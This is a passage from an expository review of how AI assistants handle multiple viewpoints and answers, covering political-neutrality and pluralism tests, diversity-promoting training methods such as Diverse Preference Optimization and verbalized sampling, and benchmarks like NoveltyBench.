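Users' judgments are another possible standard. Harrison (2025) reports on research by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Many of the models, when prompted to be more neutral, gave answers that more users trusted. Because both parties saw the same slant, the finding is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But the research measures how replies seem to users, and an accurate reply can seem slanted.

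Tests of Overton pluralism measure which views a reply contains. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to label replies to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". This test is crude because a reply is labeled "both" even if it mentions the opposing view in only half a sentence, and because many disputes have more than two positions.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues have since built a benchmark that measures how many of a set of viewpoints a reply covers. If people hold five distinct views on assisted dying and a reply represents two of them, a simple coverage score would be 0.4. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between the benchmark's score and political neutrality, meaning that replies that seemed more neutral tended to represent fewer of the legitimate viewpoints. This may be because a cautious reply stays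 near the center and never makes the case that people on either side would make for themselves. Some replies could still do well on both measures, but a developer who trains only for neutrality can't assume that the replies will also be pluralistic.

*Coordinates of Capability* also describes work by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi on which political views a model will express and which it will refuse to. They found that the width of the range a model will express is separate from its average position. Two models might both be centrist on immigration on average, while one will argue for anything from open borders to a complete ban and the other will defend only moderate changes. A test that reports only the average position would give the same result for both.

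### Whether setting out the views is enough

People who want assistants to set out the different views argue that forming opinions is part of running one's own life. Users can't inspect the training that produced an assistant's opinions, and its developer may have commercial or political reasons to prefer some of them. Expertise also carries less authority on questions of value than on questions of fact. An assistant trained on every study of assisted dying may have more information about safeguards than a patient, but that gives it no better claim to decide how much control over death should matter to the patient.

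Critics reply that some moral answers are better than others and that a balanced list conceals this. Suppose someone asks whether it is all right to read a partner's private messages out of curiosity. A reply with a paragraph for each side would present a weak excuse as a serious position. A thoughtful friend would say it is wrong and explain why, giving the person a definite argument to accept or reject. An openly stated opinion may also be easier to resist than a selective list, because readers can discount an argument when they know its conclusion but can't easily notice a view the assistant left out.

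The evidence doesn't settle this dispute. Assistants that helped people think about dilemmas without recommending anything still briefly shifted those people's priorities, so withholding an opinion doesn't prevent influence. But the tests of political balance score replies, or users' impressions of them, and don't compare the reasoning of people who read a range of views with that of people who read an argument for one conclusion.

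Someone must also choose which views to include. Feng and colleagues' Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system described in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning*, combines replies from several models that each represent a community. Whoever selects the communities largely determines the range of views. The same problem arises when a company consults the public. For cases where the best behavior may be a matter of opinion, OpenAI had people rank four replies to each prompt. Three were meant to cover different realistic opinions about how to answer, but OpenAI had generated them, so participants chose from a range the company had set. They could at least explain their choices and write their own criteria.

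*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that the people on each side of a dispute judge whether an answer is neutral. Its standard, maximum equal approval, is that the same percentage of each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. Under this standard, a reply about assisted dying that satisfies 60% of both supporters and opponents is better than one that satisfies 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents, or one that satisfies 30% of both.

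This standard doesn't require a company to rank the views, but someone still has to define the sides. It also works badly when one side is wrong about the facts. If people who blame vaccines for autism approve only of replies that treat the link as plausible, an assistant can reach equal approval only by misleading them or by displeasing everyone else too. Equal approval therefore suits the part of a dispute that is about values, once the assistant has stated the facts.

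An assistant that chooses which views to present still has less power than one that chooses the answer, because a reader who sees four positions can reject three of them. Others can also check the assistant's selection if the developer publishes its rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and if the assistant is open about what it selected. In a reply about assisted dying, the assistant could mention that it has covered only the debate about terminally ill adults and left out proposals to include people with mental illness, so that the user can ask about them.

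## Training and testing assistants on when to offer alternatives

Ordinary training gives a language model no reward for offering several good answers, because it scores each reply alone. Suppose a model writes four replies to someone who wants a present for their mother, and a reward model scores each idea out of 10:

| Four replies | Scores | Average score | Different good ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
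| **Flowers every time** | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 1 |
| **Flowers, a scarf, a cookbook, theater tickets** | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 |
| **The same four ideas with slightly different scores** | 8, 7.8, 7.8, 7.8 | 7.85 | 4 |

The varied group in the second row scores no higher than four suggestions of flowers. In the last row, a small difference in scores reduces variety. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each score with the group's average. Flowers score 0.15 above the average and the other ideas 0.05 below it, so training makes flowers more likely and the other ideas less likely.

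Giving equally good replies equal scores would not guarantee variety either. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model would earn as much reward by always giving the same one as by varying its replies. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model preserves some variety, but a strong penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

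### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling requires no training. A developer can prompt the model for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The developer can also request only replies with a probability below 10%, which brings out less common ones. A program can then show all five jokes or draw one for each user.

*Verbalized Sampling* explains that the method works because the most typical reply depends on the kind of request. For one joke, it is a familiar joke, while for five jokes with probabilities, it is a range of jokes closer to what the model learned before post-training. When the researchers asked directly for a US state, models kept naming California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

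People rated pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One reply per request | Five replies per request | Five replies with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poems** | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| **Stories** | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| **Jokes** | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for five produced nearly all the gain, while for stories the gain came from adding probabilities. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones. On questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state, the method produced a wider range of answers, and almost all were still correct.

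*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities when models listed answers to simple questions. After up to 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the answer space with a plain request and 87% with a request for probabilities. A small Llama model had covered 92% and 94%, respectively. When the answers are short facts, a plain request for all of them seems to work about as well as asking for probabilities.

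Users could also misread the stated probabilities, which describe how typical a reply is. Someone who sees "40%" beside a remedy could wrongly conclude that it works for 40% of people.

Jang and colleagues found that a model's actual choices may not match the probabilities it states. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to close this gap, using rewards that depend on a whole group of replies. It distinguishes this aim from restoring variety. If a model should choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, an even split would be more varied but wrong.

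### Choosing rare good replies as training examples

Diverse Preference Optimization changes which replies a model learns from:

1. The model writes many replies to the same request.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. A program forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. If the scores run from 2 to 10 and each group covers a quarter of that range, the groups are 8 to 10 and 2 to 4.
4. The program picks the most unusual reply from the high-scoring group (*y*⁺) and the least unusual from the low-scoring group (*y*⁻).
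5. Training makes *y*⁺ more likely relative to *y*⁻.

Ordinary preference training would pair the reply that scored 10 with the one that scored 2. Here a rare idea that scored 8 can take the place of a common one that scored 10. The researchers tried several measures of how unusual a reply is, including its probability under the model and how rare its words are among the other replies. The last step uses the same formula as ordinary preference training and makes this quantity as small as possible:

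−log σ(*β* log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − *β* log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻*ᶻ*)

As before, π₀ is the original model, π the model in training and *β* the strength of the pull toward the original.

In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues prompted a small Llama model 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. The original model produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Different values as a share of valid replies averaged 24% for the original model, 9% after ordinary preference training and 54% after the new method. Lanchantin and colleagues report an improvement of 45.6%, which is the difference in percentage points between the last two figures. The share after the new method was more than six times the share after ordinary preference training, with about the same quality score.

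In another test, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 replies from the ordinarily trained model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The new method produced 58 different words, and none appeared more than five times. Across all titles, one version of the method increased variety by 74.6% over ordinary training but lowered the quality score by 6.4%. When the original Llama model turned the words into full stories, though, the stories contained only 15% more different words. Even this figure may overstate how much more varied the stories were, because stories that use different words can still have the same plot.

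### Rewarding replies for differing from one another

A developer can also change the reward itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each reply's quality score by the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier decides which replies differ. With invented quality scores, four suggestions for a present would earn:

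| Reply | Quality | Share of other replies that differ | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowers** | 8 | 2/3 | 5.3 | +0.2 |
| **Flowers, in other words** | 8 | 2/3 | 5.3 | +0.2 |
| **A cookbook** | 7.8 | 1 | 7.8 | +2.7 |
| **A bag of gravel** | 2 | 1 | 2 | −3.1 |

Training now favors the cookbook most. Multiplication also keeps the bag of gravel from earning much just for being unusual.

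Li and colleagues trained two Llama models this way and tested them on NoveltyBench, which counts meaningfully different replies. The larger model averaged 2.95 such replies before training, 2.31 after ordinary reward training and 4.26 after training with the new reward. The model trained with the new reward also won more quality comparisons than the ordinarily trained one. The gain in variety is less certain because the classifier used in training learned from the same human judgments as the one in NoveltyBench, so the model may have learned what that kind of classifier counts as different.

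In one example, a shopper looking for a leather wallet asked for a single website and said they didn't need an explanation. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. The retrained model suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, so shoppers as a group would see three suggestions even though each would still get only one. But every reply also gave several reasons, despite the shopper's request.

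Another approach gives one reward to a whole set of replies. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes the basic version, called set reinforcement learning, in which every reply in the set receives the same credit. A faulty proof would then benefit from being in a set with two good ones. *SPIRAL* (2026) instead forms many sets from the same replies and credits each reply with the average result of the sets that contain it.

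Suppose a model writes Euclid's proof twice, the proof from Fermat numbers once and a faulty proof once. Each pair of replies earns one point for each different valid proof it contains. Pairs with the Fermat proof average 1.67 points, those with a given copy of Euclid's proof 1.33, and those with the faulty proof 1. The average over all six pairs is 1.33, so training makes the Fermat proof more likely and the faulty one less likely, and it doesn't change the likelihood of Euclid's proof.

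These rewards still don't depend on whether the user needs variety. *DARL* (2026) comes closer by adjusting the reward to the model's confidence. Training lets replies differ more from the reference answer when the model gives that answer a high probability, and keeps them close to it when the probability is low. However, the method encourages different ways of expressing a consistent answer, so it may do little for a student who needs another proof.

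### Training a model to write several answers in one reply

The rewards described so far mainly make separate replies differ, so one user may still see only one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to put several answers in the same reply. The reward is the number of listed answers that are valid:

*R* = Σ 1[*a*ᵢ is valid], where the sum runs over the *K* answers in the reply

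The term in brackets counts as 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if it isn't. A separate reward discourages repeated answers. In another version, the model also states a confidence *q*ᵢ for each answer, and the reward subtracts the average squared error of these confidences:

*R* − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − 1[*a*ᵢ is valid])²

An assistant minimizes its expected squared error by reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer is valid with probability *p* and the assistant states a confidence of *q*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

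In one example, a patient is underweight, has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model lists tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.30 each. If only tuberculosis is valid, the average squared error is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.18, so the reward is 0.82.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on simulated medical cases for which several diagnoses can be valid. They compared three answers in one reply with three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer:

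| | Score for finding valid diagnoses | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained to give one answer** | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| **Same model, asked for three** | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| **Trained to give three answers** | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

Training a model to list several diagnoses produced more valid ones than changing the prompt did. But the first diagnosis in the list was right less often than the single answer from a model trained to give one, so a patient who read only the first would be worse off. In the versions that stated their confidence, accuracy fell from 55% to 43%.

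The model's confidence was well calibrated on the medical cases, where answers with a stated confidence of 40% were right about 40% of the time. Calibration was much worse on trivia questions from which the researchers had removed some necessary information. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A reader would wrongly conclude that one of them had to be correct.

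The instructions always asked for a fixed number of answers, usually three, so the model learned what to put in a list but not when to write one. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the answers in one reply can still be too alike. With a single fixed reward, the variety within each set of answers soon stopped growing. The paper addresses this by rewarding sets whose answers are good in different ways. For example, one suggested present might be cheap and another might last a long time.

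### Similar candidates hide what people prefer

Training on people's choices can't teach a model about options those people never saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the religious users still have to pick one, and the developer learns nothing about what they wanted.

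To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between replies that the researchers had written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country. Nearly all the English replies from 21 language models leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and the replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

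Developers usually draw candidate replies independently, so one reply has no effect on the next. The researchers instead asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". This is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply that emphasized economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

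The researchers then fine-tuned models to favor particular values. Models tuned on independently drawn candidates expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, while those tuned on the more varied candidates did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Replies from one model prompted for variety were better training data than independent replies from 21 models. However, GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results. The experiments show that varied candidates make a preference easier to learn, but not that users were happier.

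The group used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap could help decide when to offer alternatives, because a prompt that divides people evenly is a better candidate than one on which they agree. But people can also disagree because some are wrong about a fact, so disagreement alone isn't enough to decide.

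### How such training can go wrong

A model rewarded for different answers may pad its replies with near-copies. Puri and colleagues show three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. One repeatedly divides each number by 10. The other two turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, but one stores the text in variables first. The researchers' measure counts all three as different because the structure of the code differs, even though a user would learn the same method from either of the last two.

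The same rewards can encourage invented alternatives. If a question has one valid answer and the model must list three, the basic reward for valid answers doesn't penalize the two false ones. Stating confidence barely helps, since a false answer given 10% confidence lowers the reward by only 0.003 when there are three answers.

A developer could give 1 point for each valid answer and subtract a fixed penalty *c* from the reward for every answer listed. Adding an answer that is valid with probability *p* would then change the expected reward by *p* − *c*, so the model should include it only if *p* is above *c*. With a penalty of 0.3, a second capital of France would not qualify, but if a user asked for the name of a physicist, hundreds of well-known ones would, because all of them are valid answers. So the reward would have to count answers that help the user, rather than all valid ones, and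 people would have to judge which answers help.

Training only on open-ended questions could also teach a model to hedge on settled facts. A model that has learned to present several perspectives on careers and poems might do the same when asked whether vaccines cause autism. Including questions with one right answer, and penalizing replies that express needless doubt about it, should reduce this risk.

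People who rate replies may prefer a confident single answer, and standard training can magnify even a mild preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply with one proof and 40% prefer a reply that also mentions another. A standard reward model turns these shares into a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a *β* of 0.1, the value Lanchantin and colleagues used, the formula for reward training multiplies the odds of the single-proof reply by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the two replies were equally likely before training, the single-proof reply would appear 98% of the time afterward.

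Collecting more ratings would not correct this, because the reward model would only estimate the same preference more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the same point about raters' preference for typical text. Raters also see one conversation at a time, so they can't tell that a million other people received the same answer.

### How NoveltyBench counts useful replies

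*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that Li and colleagues used. The test contains 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa. A model replies to each prompt ten times, and a classifier groups two replies together if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, so two stories with the same plot but different names count as one. The model's score for distinct replies is the number of groups.

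A second score, called utility, takes account of quality. It assumes that after each reply, a user asks for another with probability *s*, which the researchers set at 0.8. With *k* replies, the score is

utility = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *sᵏ*) · Σ *s*ⁱ⁻¹*u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the quality of reply *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, or zero if it belongs to the same group as an earlier reply. If every reply has a quality of 8, a model scores 1.8 for ten versions of one answer, 4.4 for three different answers followed by seven repeats, and 8 for ten different answers.

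Results for models from 2024 and early 2025 show why both scores matter. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.7 distinct replies on average, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had higher utility (3.3 compared with 2.8) because the small model's replies were worse.

The classifier agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs. Jain and colleagues later found that its judgments correlated with those of their own labelers at only 0.60, lower than a simple embedding measure did. For questions with several correct answers, the correlation was 0.13, though this was based on just 15 pairs.

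Jain and colleagues also criticize tests that contain only open-ended questions, on which more variety can only raise a model's score. A model trained for such a test could give a different capital of France each time it was asked and still score well, because the test has no factual questions. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, describe models giving nearly identical replies to creative requests and varied false answers to factual ones. A test must include both open-ended and factual questions to detect both errors.

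### A test of the decision itself

One could test the decision with pairs of questions that look alike but need different treatment:

| One valid answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of Bolivia? |
| Which real number has a cube of 27? | Which real number has a square of 9? |
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Who wrote a good horror novel? |

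Similar wording prevents an assistant from doing well by reacting to phrases such as "give me some ideas". The assistant would receive each question without any instruction to list alternatives, and the test would record four kinds of error separately:

- **Missed alternatives:** the reply leaves out another answer that would have helped the user.
- **Needless alternatives:** the reply adds answers or doubt to a question that needs neither.
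- **Invalid alternatives:** the reply lists a false answer or repeats one in other words.
- **Order effects:** users choose differently when the same answers appear in another order.

To measure order effects, researchers would show the same list in different orders to randomly chosen users. If 60% choose Euclid's proof when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, its position accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points.

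A single overall score could hide which errors an assistant makes. Suppose a selective assistant misses 15% of needed alternatives and adds needless ones to 10% of the other questions. Two simpler assistants always give one answer or always give three. Counting only these two kinds of error, the share of replies with an error depends on how many questions need alternatives:

| | 10% of questions need alternatives | 75% of questions need alternatives |
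|---|---|---|
| **Always gives one answer** | 10% | 75% |
| **Always gives three answers** | 90% | 25% |
| **Selective** | 10.5% | 13.75% |

In the first column, the assistant that never offers an alternative comes out slightly ahead. It is unclear which column is closer to reality. Kirsten and colleagues conclude from a sample of WildChat queries that many real requests have several valid answers. *NoveltyBench*, which draws on the same collection, states that the vast majority of WildChat prompts don't allow more than one. Neither statement shows how many users would benefit from an alternative.

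Parts of this test exist. *MAPLE* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to label factual questions as having one valid answer, having several, or being unsure. The instructions also cover answers that change over time or depend on a system of classification. *MAPLE* keeps only the questions with one answer, but a test of when to offer alternatives could keep both kinds.

Other researchers have scored answers to questions with several correct options. *TCMQA* (2026), a test of knowledge of traditional Chinese medicine, has 2,386 such questions, with an average of 3.5 correct options each. One small model chose 1.8 options on average. Of its choices, 81% were correct, but it found 42% of the correct options. Reporting both percentages distinguishes missed answers from invalid ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that eight models taking a cybersecurity test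 gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of questions with several correct options. The wording of some questions encouraged this, so giving one letter doesn't always reflect a lack of knowledge.

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether an assistant invents alternatives, because the tests supply the options. Jain and colleagues included both kinds of question, but they collected several replies to each instead of testing whether an assistant would volunteer alternatives in a single reply. Kirsten and colleagues' follow-up requests could show whether a model could have supplied an alternative it missed. The matched pairs and the combined scoring of all four errors are still only a proposal.

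### A test of what users end up with

Even an assistant that makes no errors on such a test could make a population's thinking less varied if it shows everyone the same good list. To measure this effect, researchers need users' final answers. They could randomly assign people to an assistant that gives one answer, one that gives everyone the same list, one that varies its answers between users, or no assistant. People would then write, choose or decide something for themselves, and the researchers would compare how much the results vary within each group.

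For example, students might use an assistant to learn why there are infinitely many primes, then write a proof from memory a week later. If the assistant gives a single answer, 90% of the correct proofs might be Euclid's and 10% might use Fermat numbers, which gives an effective number of 1.2 proofs. If it mentions other approaches, the shares might be 70%, 20% and 10% for three proofs, which gives an effective number of 1.9. The researchers would also count correct proofs, because seeing several approaches might lower the share of students who succeed, say from 80% to 65%.

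The test would need many questions, because one group's answers to one question give only a single measure of spread. It should also run for months and include tasks without the assistant, to show whether any effect builds up, fades or carries over to people's own thinking. And it should vary how many people in a class or workplace use the assistant, since the effect on variety can change as more people adopt it.

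Doshi and Hauser's experiment with stories and Kumar and colleagues' experiment with essays used parts of this design, but they covered short writing tasks and did not test an assistant that decides when to offer alternatives. A population test of such an assistant, with repeated use and checks of whether people's answers are right, has been proposed but not yet run.
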